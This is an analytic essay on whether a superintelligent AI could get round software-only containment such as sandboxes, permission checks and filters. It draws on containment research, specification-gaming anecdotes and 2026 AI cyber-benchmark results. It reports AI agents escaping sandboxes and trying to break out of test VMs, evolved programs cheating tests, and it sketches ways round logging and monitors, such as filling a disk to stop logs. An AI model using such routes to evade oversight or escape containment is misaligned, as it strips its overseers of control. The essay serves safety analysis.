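# Would a superintelligent system beat human designers at getting round software-only constraints?

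## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A common argument in AI safety is that software-only limits would not contain a superintelligent AI system, because the system would find ways round them that its human designers missed. These limits are ordinary engineering measures such as sandboxes, permission checks and filters.

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to test how well it can program. Ten engineers build a software environment for the test. The model may read and change files in one folder and run programs there, but it may not open any other folder, reach the internet, or alter the team's log of its actions. Software enforces all of these rules, and it runs on the same kind of server that the company uses for everything else. According to the argument, a superintelligent model would find a way around the engineers' rules.

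### The constraint

The engineers have written a sandbox, a software environment that restricts what a program inside it can read, change or contact. Just Security called a sandbox "a virtual jail cell" when writing about a 2026 case in which OpenAI's models got out of one and breached other organisations' systems. A virtual machine is a heavier version that imitates a whole computer, so the program inside deals with the imitation. A permission check is a single step that allows or refuses one request, such as opening a file. A filter inspects what goes in or comes out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls these measures containment, which sets what an agent is able to do, and distinguishes them from supervising what it does.

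So the constraint is outside the model. Training a model to be obedient is a different kind of safeguard, with its own literature and problems.

Suppose the engineers' permission check gives the wrong answer for one rare kind of file request. This is a flaw, or vulnerability, meaning an error in a program, its settings or its design that lets someone do what the constraint was meant to forbid. An exploit is a series of actions that successfully uses the flaw, in this case to open a forbidden file. Building an exploit takes a different skill from finding the flaw.

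"Bypass" is the wider word and covers any route that leaves the constraint without effect, including routes where no line of code is wrong. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described some of these in 1973, in work on stopping ordinary programs from leaking data. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* traces the AI version back to Lampson and gives the example of a program that controls a processor's cooling fan and uses it to send signals. The fan works as intended, but the designers never thought of it as a means of communication.

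"Software-only" means that only programs enforce the limit. If the company moved its model to a server with no network connection, bought chips that run only approved programs, or made two employees sign off on every file that leaves, the constraint would no longer be software-only and the argument would need further premises. The software would still matter, though. On the disconnected server, for example, the company's log would still depend on a permission check. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, point out that disconnecting a machine from the internet does nothing to protect the tests, the monitoring system or the hardware itself from tampering.

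"Designers" means the people who build and maintain the constraint, plus the tools they use, which in 2026 include AI. For example, the ten engineers can use a model of their own to look for flaws in the sandbox before the new model runs in it.

### What "superintelligent" adds

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The argument here works only if those tasks include finding flaws in software. If they do, it seems true by definition that a superintelligent system is better than human engineers at finding flaws.

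The definition is only about skill. The engineers move first, can read all of their own source code, have their tools, and may have months to work. A definition can't settle whether the model's greater skill would let it find an unpatched vulnerability that the engineers don't know about, because that is a question of fact.

It also matters what kind of superiority one has in mind, since at least three are in play.

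The simplest form of superintelligence is speed. In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being the prisoner of masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get through five years of thought in under three minutes of the masters' time. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity". *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a book-length case against building superintelligence, uses a smaller factor of hundreds of times human speed, which would still give the model about a working year for each day the engineers work.

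Given enough hardware, a company can also run a thousand copies of a model as easily as one, and each copy could work on a different part of the sandbox's code. Aguirre expects such groups of copies to be much larger and more effective than any group of people.

Quality of thought is the hardest to define. Vinge called it "strong superhumanity" and admitted that it was hard to describe. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. A system with this advantage might find a type of bypass for which the engineers have no concept.

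The ten engineers can match speed and numbers, at least in part, by running more AI tools for longer. They can get better thinking only if somebody has already built a tool that thinks as well as the model they are trying to contain. Vinge noticed in 1993 that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to rely on the fast-thinking kind, and it helps to check which kind any version of the argument relies on.

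### From Vinge to Bostrom

Vinge introduced his prisoner in reply to Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". The prisoner's means of escape differs between printings. In the original symposium text, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the prisoner comes up with "helpful advice" that incidentally leads to freedom, so the weak point is the jailer. In the magazine version, the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape", which could involve any method.

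In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered the ideal of a leakproof arrangement, in which people develop AI inside a simulated world and nothing gets out. He concluded that it could not work for a superintelligence, because people have to observe the simulation for it to be useful, and a system that understands human psychology can shape what they observe until they let it out. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems, because he thought this was safer than giving them bodies.

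Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to formalise Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, but claimed only that it "might delay" the harm. Yampolskiy (2022) is more pessimistic, arguing that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, examines a confined system that only answers questions. It concludes that such a system is not particularly safe, because its answers could still manipulate people, but that it is "strictly safer" than a general one.

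Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these proposals to a much larger audience under the name "boxing". Bostrom also suggested tripwires, monitors that shut a system down when it appears to be behaving dangerously. Babcock and colleagues reply that a system with full control over its own hardware might remove its tripwires, though they think security boundaries inside the container could prevent this.

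Little of this history concerns software flaws. The machine typically escapes by persuading or fooling a person. Babcock and colleagues reviewed the field in 2017 and saw encouraging progress on the human side of the problem, but "essentially no work" on preventing an AI from hacking its way to the internet. The two routes need different evidence, because a finding that chatbots are very persuasive has almost no bearing on whether one could defeat a permission check.

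### Who makes the claim about software

Babcock and colleagues give one of the clearest statements of the claim. They searched a public database of known vulnerabilities for common virtualisation and sandboxing products, and found that every major product they checked had had critical flaws within the previous two years. People were still discovering new flaws at a rate that suggested many more would follow. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that are "easy enough for a human to find", but saw "no reason to think" that any of these products could withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence.

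With that wording, they report only a lack of grounds for trust, not grounds for expecting failure. They also recommended building containers from several dissimilar layers to test AI systems while researchers work on something more permanent. Babcock puts the engineer's view as "Vulns aren't magic" on a slide in *The AGI Containment Problem*.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, writing that where no mathematical proof of safety exists, it is "very likely that malicious AGIs will find the vulnerabilities and exploit them". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about human level in every area.) People who repeat this claim tend to leave out two qualifiers, that the AGIs are malicious and that the software lacks a proof. Later in the paper, they write only that sufficiently powerful AGIs "may well" find the way through. They object to unproved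 software, and their remedy is largely software with machine-checked proofs, running on secure hardware. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) justifies this high standard on the grounds that guardrails try to prevent harm, and against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough".

Aguirre sees "no meaningful way" for people to be in control of a runaway superhuman system, whatever the safeguard, so his claim covers more than sandboxes. But he also proposes limits on the computation available to AI and wants security measures built into the chips to help enforce them, which fits with distrust of software alone.

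Security specialists have begun to say something similar about existing models. Schneier (2026) wrote "It won't work" about the idea in the title of *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

### Two claims under one name

People draw two very different conclusions from the argument. The comparative claim is that the system finds flaws better than the designers do. The catastrophic claim is that it therefore escapes and does great harm.

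Babcock and colleagues' remark about sandboxing products is an almost pure example of the comparative claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) illustrates the catastrophic claim. It summarises a school of thought on which activating a superintelligence before solving alignment (the problem of giving it the right goals) means losing control for good and almost certainly ending human civilisation. In support, it quotes Bostrom's statement that once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, "it would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences". Bostrom's sentence goes from the machine's existence to the loss of control without including a step at which a constraint fails.

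In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, about their work at the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe the popular story in which AI becomes "all but omnipotent" once it far surpasses human intellect. They hypothesise that computation, information theory and physics would still constrain it.

An example shows how far apart the two claims are. If the company's model can find forty flaws in the sandbox where the engineers found twelve, the comparative claim is true by a wide margin, even though nothing bad has happened. The model may have found the forty because an engineer asked it for a security review, in which case the sandbox will soon be much stronger.

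### The six conditions

Getting from "the model is very capable" to "the sandbox fails and disaster follows" takes six things.

1. Existence: a bypass exists. On the day the model starts work, the sandbox has at least one hole, whether a flaw, a mistaken setting or a channel nobody considered.
2. Discovery: the system can find it. The model has to manage this from where it sits, with the information and computing time it has there.
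3. Advantage: it does so before the designers. If an engineer, or an engineer's scanning tool, closes the hole on Monday, then finding it on Tuesday is worth nothing.
4. Opportunity: the system can use the bypass before someone or something stops it. The model needs a working exploit, and it needs to finish before an alarm goes off or the test ends.
5. Motive: something leads the system to try. This need not be malice or a wish for freedom. At the security startup Armadin, an agent doing a routine hacking exercise tried to break out of its virtual machine after reasoning that the answer might be reachable from outside, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026).
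6. Sufficiency: nothing outside the software prevents the harm. A model that leaves the sandbox is, to begin with, a program on a company server. Great harm takes further steps, and people, institutions and physical obstacles stand in the way of some of them.

The comparative claim requires existence, discovery and advantage. If those hold, the model has a route out of the sandbox that the engineers have missed. If opportunity and motive also hold, the model escapes. The catastrophic claim requires these five conditions and sufficiency, all in the same run of the same system. An attempt that trips an alarm and a separate, undetected escape that causes no serious harm do not together make a catastrophe.

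Several of the conditions can't be settled until someone states a threat model, which is an account of the adversary's assumed knowledge, goals and capabilities. Here it would specify whether the company's model has a copy of the sandbox's source code, how much time it has, and whether it can fail and try again without anyone noticing. Two people can agree about how capable superintelligence would be and still disagree about whether the sandbox would hold, because one assumes the system has an hour and the other assumes it has a year.

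### Why being better is neither enough nor always needed

Let *B* be the set of all bypasses in the sandbox as the engineers first wrote it. Let *D* be the bypasses in *B* that the engineers find and close before the model runs, and let *S* be those the model can find in the time it has. The model has a usable route only if *S* contains a bypass that is not in *D*. This differs from being the better searcher, which means roughly that *S* would be larger than *D* if the model and the engineers searched on equal terms.

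Being better than the designers at finding bypasses does not guarantee the model a way out. If the designers close every bypass, so that *D* equals *B*, even a model capable of finding them all would have none left to use. Calling the model "superintelligent" does not rule this out, though whether designers can close every bypass, or know that they have, is a separate question.

A model can also escape a sandbox without being better than the engineers at finding bypasses. Suppose the sandbox starts with 100 bypasses and the engineers close 95 of them. The model can find only three, but one of those is among the five that remain. It can therefore escape even though the engineers found far more bypasses.

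Designers also leave weaknesses that take almost no searching to find. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years.

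## Why a stronger searcher finds what designers miss

A bypass that none of the engineers has thought of is more dangerous than a weakness as obvious as that launch code, and there is a general argument for expecting such bypasses to exist.

When the ten engineers design the sandbox, they work from a simplified picture of it: a folder the model may use, a permission check in front of everything else, and a log that only the logging program can write to. They ask how the model might get past each part and block every route they think of. The model doesn't need the simplified picture, because it can run something on the real server, look at the result and try something else. Suppose it fills its own folder with large files, which it is allowed to do, until the disk is full and the logging program has nowhere to write. The permission check on the log still works as designed, but the engineers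 never considered that the log could run out of space.

Bypasses are actions that the server permits because the engineers didn't block them, and a stronger searcher will find more of them. The size of this advantage depends on how much a real system permits that its designers didn't anticipate.

### Rich domains

Writers on AI alignment call a domain "rich", relative to our own intelligence, if it meets two conditions. It must have too many options, arranged too irregularly, for us to find all the best strategies by searching, and its known rules must not let us easily exclude some event or show that some goal is out of reach.

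Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that even a flawless player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, so a superintelligence could do no better.

The rules of chess fix every outcome in theory, but *Is Chess Predictable* (Barzangi, 2026) puts the number of possible games at 10<sup>120</sup>, too many for any physical computer to work through. A strong player can therefore win with a plan that the weaker player never considered. But no player, however strong, can move a bishop from a light square to a dark one. Chess is rich if the goal is to win and closed if the goal is to get that bishop onto a dark square, so it makes little sense to call a domain rich without specifying the goal.

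In a chess game between two people in a room, a player can also annoy the opponent, offer a bribe, swap pieces while the opponent looks away or tamper with the cameras. Even tic-tac-toe offers many more options when it is played in the real world. In Arbital's example, the perfect player gets a message out to a bystander, offering them twenty thousand dollars to punch the human opponent in the face.

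A domain is rich "relative to our own intelligence", so even tic-tac-toe is rich for a small child. The engineers' tools count as part of their intelligence, which means a sandbox that was rich for ten people with a text editor might be less rich for ten people with a good AI system.

### Predicting moves and predicting results

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly could play at least as well by making them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that people who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its moves without a machine's help. They can still predict that it will probably win.

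Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. A spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The spectator's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, yet he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength he missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. By the same reasoning, an engineer should worry more about a strange file request from a superintelligent model than about one from a program that makes requests at random.

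A stronger searcher still needs a starting position from which it can win. Deep Blue's programmers could expect a win because they knew the program's goal and the starting position gave it a fair chance. Had they started it with a bare king against a king and queen, its moves might still have been hard to predict, but it could not have won, because a lone king can't give checkmate. In a sandbox, the engineers choose the starting position. They don't have to predict the model's actions if they can show that no sequence of permitted actions opens the forbidden folder, which is the aim of a mathematical proof.

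### Strategies we can't foresee or recognise

An agent is "cognitively uncontainable" if we can't think of all the strategies it might use. A model that fits this definition could still have no way out of its sandbox.

Greater intelligence is the classic reason a system finds strategies its designers miss, but Arbital allows for another. An agent that is less competent than people overall may search a part of the space of possible strategies that people handle badly, and its strategies will then surprise them too.

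In the strong form, we wouldn't recognise the winning strategy even if we saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example of someone from the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would make no sense to them because they don't know the facts that explain why it works.

This difference affects how much monitoring can help. If the engineers just didn't think of the model's escape plan, a reviewer who reads the plan can see the danger and stop it. If the plan is of the strong kind, the reviewer would not see the danger even in a complete and honest log of everything the model intends to do.

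A case from physics comes close to the strong form. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Rana Adhikari of Caltech and his team used AI software to look for improvements to LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves. The software could freely combine components such as lenses, mirrors and lasers. Its first designs were incomprehensible. The team found a way to tidy them up, but Adhikari said he would still have called the result ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The team took months to work out that an extra three-kilometre ring for circulating the light was probably reducing quantum noise, based on theoretical ideas that Russian physicists had published decades earlier. With that design, LIGO could have been 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start.

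So experts looked at a good design and didn't recognise it as one. But they could see that it worked before they knew why, and they eventually understood it using existing physics. A security reviewer might do the same with an unfamiliar exploit, though probably not in an afternoon's test.

### The one-in-three claim

The writers who developed these concepts first claimed that almost all real-world problems occupy rich domains, or might for all we know. Because "almost all" and "might" are vague, they replaced this claim with a working rule that we should give any superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable. They make an exception for a system whose options are no more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether a mathematical statement has a proof from the standard axioms of set theory.

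One in three is a minimum degree of belief that the engineers' list of the model's options is incomplete. It isn't a probability of escape, and nobody derived it from data. It mostly serves to set a burden of proof. Engineers who accept that chance shouldn't rely on the list for safety, and the same would be true at one in ten.

One argument for the claim is that most things in the real world affect most other things, so a system that looks isolated probably isn't. This is true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because an effect is useful only to someone who can control it. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but we wouldn't expect even a superintelligence to be able to steer the Moon this way.

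The other argument is historical. People in the 10th century could not have foreseen how people in the 20th would solve problems, although both had the same kind of brain. There is no obvious reason why ours should be the first generation to know the real laws of the universe.

This comparison is good evidence that large surprises happen, but it is weak evidence of what a better mind could do with the facts we already have. Intelligence hardly changed over that time, while the 20th century had a thousand more years of experiments, instruments and records. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the very strong claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The blogger titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory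 and Newton's differ by far too little for a webcam to register, so at best the system would have a long list of theories and no way to choose between them.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a direct way to study the question, proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Researchers would remove general relativity from an AI system's training data, give the system only the earlier observations and see whether it arrives at similar principles. Success would make the historical argument much stronger, because the system would not have had the extra centuries of experiments.

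The shortage of experiments is a weak objection in the case of a sandbox, though. Testing a theory of gravity may require an eclipse or a satellite, but a model can often test how a program handles a strange input by running it, thousands of times if necessary.

Some people doubt the claim because they think intelligence has ceilings. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that people would be at a serious disadvantage if they were far below the ceiling on many important skills, but much less so if they were already close to it. Its article *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses chaos theory to show that some predictions are impossible at any level of intelligence. In pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each collision, according to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, so an error of one nanometre would become a quarter of a metre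 after twelve collisions. The same essay argues that these limits wouldn't prevent a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. Such limits seem especially weak as a defence of software, because engineers work hard to make computers give the same output for the same input.

Well-understood domains are a better reason for doubt. We know enough chemistry to say that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, whoever does the mixing. Proponents of strong uncontainability accept this example. They leave open how confident anyone could reasonably be of having contained an AI in a computational sandbox with no rich output channels, and ask whether the upper limit is closer to 20% or 80%.

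### Search without intelligence

Experiments with evolutionary algorithms show what very simple searchers can find. Such an algorithm makes many candidate designs, scores them, copies the best with random changes and repeats, all without understanding the task.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 logic cells in a corner of a reconfigurable chip. Thompson allowed no clock or timing components, which an engineer would normally include. Many people thought the task impossible, because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds while the tones have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. The algorithm tried 50 designs per generation on the real chip and had a working circuit by about generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took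 two to three weeks on a desktop PC and tested at most 250,000 of roughly 10<sup>542</sup> possible designs.

The final circuit used only 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suspected they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also depended on temperature, and it began to make errors with a 60-watt bulb next to the chip or with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening.

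Thompson explains why a human designer would not have produced this. People can't solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once, so to design a circuit on paper they must break it into parts, restrict how the parts interact and then reason about the parts. The algorithm did no reasoning, so it didn't need these restrictions. However, Thompson deliberately gave it this freedom, and nobody was trying to stop it from using the chip's physics.

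*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a more surprising experiment. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, at 25 kHz. The algorithm had ten transistors and no capacitors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Layzell had made this possible by rewarding any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Some of the true oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

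The same thing happens when everything takes place inside a computer. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand stories from researchers, including these:

| Task | What the researchers expected | What emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | Good play | Moves so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed |
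| Repair a faulty program so that its output matches stored answers | A corrected program | A program that deleted the stored answers, which gave it a perfect score |
| Brake a landing aircraft smoothly | Slow progress on a hard problem | A force so large that the simulator's number overflowed and came out as zero |
| Keep digital organisms from copying themselves faster, by removing fast copiers in a test | A constant copying rate | Organisms that stopped copying during the test and sped up outside it |
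| Walk with a six-legged robot whose feet never touch the ground | No solution | A robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows |

Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so we can't use their collection to estimate how often a search produces a surprise, but it does show how the designers responded. In the program-repair work, new rules eventually stopped every trick. Charles Ofria, who ran the experiment with the copying organisms, needed longer. He changed the test so that its inputs looked like those of the normal environment, but the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, and many still passed. He finally succeeded by comparing each organism's copying rate with its ancestors'. A group of physicists used an algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon, and it put all the atoms at the same point. After they corrected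 their model, the algorithm broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The designers who won could see that something had gone wrong and try again. The company's engineers may not get that chance if the first failure is an escape.

A system can therefore surprise engineers without being superintelligent, so they can't assume their sandbox is secure just because a model is less capable than they are. But they can also use a mindless search to look for holes in the sandbox before they run the model in it. According to Lehman and colleagues, the aircraft experiment led to early work on using evolution to find bugs in software.

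Intelligence probably matters most where a blind search can't tell whether it is getting closer. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, because small improvements earned nothing. A permission check similarly either opens the folder or refuses, and a request that nearly succeeds usually gets the same refusal as one that is nowhere close. A system that can read the code and work out what it would do can make progress without that feedback, unlike random variation.

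### Which kind of domain is a sandbox?

Bird and Layzell argue that a purely simulated search could not have produced the radio, because the programmer of a simulation must specify in advance everything that can affect the circuit. But even when the programmer specifies everything, a search can exploit errors in the code. The simulated aircraft landed with a force of zero because the code did not quite match what its programmer meant.

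Programs differ widely in how many cases a designer would have to check. A permission check that reads a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible inputs, and an engineer can try them all. If it reads two 64-bit numbers, there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is too many to try, though the check may be regular enough for a proof to cover every case at once. A real sandbox also relies on an operating system, a file system and much other code that many people wrote at different times, and all of it runs on chips with physical behaviour of their own. A program in the sandbox can't rewire a chip as Thompson's algorithm did, but it determines which instructions the chip carries out.

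A stronger searcher is more likely to get past the company's sandbox if opening the forbidden folder is difficult but possible, like winning a game of chess. Its extra ability won't help if the sandbox makes opening the folder impossible, just as the rules of chess prevent a bishop from ever reaching a square of the other colour.

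## How AI systems compare with human experts at finding software flaws

No AI system in 2026 is superintelligent, but several already search real software for flaws. Their results are the most direct evidence on the discovery and advantage conditions. The evidence is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws, because most tests give the model a known flaw.

### Attacks on practice networks

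A few tests require a model both to find a weakness and to exploit it. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model does this to retrieve a hidden "flag" from a target system. The UK's AI Security Institute used these challenges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* to test a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

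These challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. It estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. But the version that Anthropic gave to its partners later completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence.

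These networks had no security staff or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In the ten engineers' test, the model would have to get out before an alarm stopped it, and we can infer little from these results about whether it could.

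The scores may also be too low. Each attempt on a network could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats all such results as a lower bound on ability, since longer runs or better tools might produce higher scores.

### Building exploits for known flaws

The benchmark ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an exploit, not whether it can find one. The model receives the patch for one of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and a copy of V8 that still contains the flaw. A program scores the result against 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker likes in the whole V8 process. V8 has a sandbox meant to stop a flaw from leading deeper into the browser, so a top score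 means getting past a software-only constraint that is in everyday use.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview reached the top capability on 21 of the 41 flaws. They work at Anthropic, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. Every model in the comparison could trigger the flaws, but no other model reached the top capability under the same conditions, which suggests that exploiting a flaw takes much more skill than triggering it.

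ExploitGym is a larger benchmark, with 898 known flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other common programs. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them within two hours each, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70% of the flaws could give an attacker full control over what code runs, so 157 is about 27% of the achievable total. The main results come from runs with the usual extra security defences switched off.

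Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. A perfect score on published flaws is hard to interpret, because the model's training data may have included the answers. OpenAI had the same concern, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August. Astra took control far more often on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

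### Finding flaws nobody has reported

Whether the model has to find the flaw itself varies from test to test:

| Test | Material | Must the model find the flaw? | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws, each with a description | No, only make the program crash | Discovery and full exploits |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, each with its patch | No | Discovery |
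| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws, each with a description | No | Discovery and, in the main results, some security defences |
| CVE Rediscovery | 1,829 published flaws | Yes | Flaws that nobody has found |
| SCONE-bench, 2026 version | 12 programs that hold digital money | Yes, then exploit it | Large, general-purpose software |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | 34 web applications, without their source code | Yes, then exploit it | Other kinds of software |

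In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding source code flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many flaws software companies were reporting. Across 21 well-known organisations, the number of high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Spending also went up, which may explain part of the increase in these figures. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave companies access to Mythos Preview for checking their own software, came with up to $100 million in credits. A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. If the companies had also spent three times as much on the search, each dollar would have found only about 1.2 times as many flaws as before. Nobody has published what these organisations actually spent, so Epoch AI left open how much better Mythos Preview was on a fixed budget.

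Earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that some small models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is limited evidence, since recognising a flaw that somebody has already located is much easier than finding it in a large program. Progress at identifying flaws also doesn't guarantee equal progress at exploiting them. In Anthropic's July tests, Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

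The newest discovery score comes from Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws.) Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 89.6% for that model, which missed about 190 of the 1,829 flaws, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. The benchmark can't show that a model finds flaws that people would miss, because somebody has already found every flaw in it. A perfect score would mean only that the model had matched the combined findings of everyone who reported them.

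Discoveries of new flaws are better evidence, though harder to score. OpenAI reports that in assessments led by security experts, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. Browser sandboxes are among the most heavily tested software-only constraints, so this is strong evidence that a current model can get around a serious one. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. One of the two ways to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention.

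Astra also came across two unknown flaws in V8 during the test with 20 known ones, and used both. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the flag on 69 further tasks by a route other than the intended flaw. A model working on one problem may therefore find a bypass that nobody asked it to look for.

### False alarms

AI models sometimes report software flaws that don't exist. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* gathers the experience of early users. At the security company Palo Alto Networks, about 30% of the reports were false positives, though this fell as the company gave the model more information about the software it was searching. The networking company Cisco wrote that frontier models' claims are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". XBOW, a startup that sells automated security testing, called Mythos Preview "extremely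 powerful" for auditing source code but less so for checking whether an exploit works. It also thought the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

Vendors consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their output. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also required human review when it widened companies' access to Mythos 5 for scanning their software.

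Epoch AI's assessment was more favorable. The internet company Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, both reported few false positives. Yet curl's own result was four false positives and one minor flaw. These accounts are compatible because the share of false positives depends on how many real flaws remain. If a model produces four false positives per program, 4% of its reports will be wrong in a program with 96 flaws it can find, and 80% in a program with only one, even though the model performs no worse.

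False alarms are a bigger problem for engineers than they would be for a model trying to get out of a sandbox, because engineers have to examine every report and the model needs only one that is right. The model can also test a suspected flaw by trying to build an exploit, which Epoch AI thinks is part of the reason Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. But the model can rely on trial and error only if failed attempts have no consequences, and in a well-monitored sandbox a few wrong guesses could end the test.

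The need for human help may also shrink. OpenAI says Astra can work without a person guiding each step. Most of the complaints in Axios's article date from the spring, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the strongest models these companies could get.

### Better than which human?

"Better than human" might mean better than an average professional, the best individual, or a well-funded team with months to work. Published scores mostly compare models with one another, so comparisons with humans rely on estimates and the opinions of security staff.

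The evidence that AI systems outperform the average professional is fairly strong. Axios reports that Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws with the new models, when it usually finds five to ten a month. The company also said it did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) in under three weeks. These results compare staff who have the models with staff who don't, rather than a model with a person, but hardly any professional could work at that pace alone.

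The models look about as good as the best individual human experts at finding software flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, and Epoch AI describes the two as "perhaps comparable".

One case from ExploitBench suggests that a model can surpass specialists at exploitation. For one of the 41 flaws, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time. Cheng and colleagues report that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had once discussed the plan the model used with someone who had written a public exploit, but they "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. The model's advantage was therefore in carrying out a plan that people had already thought of.

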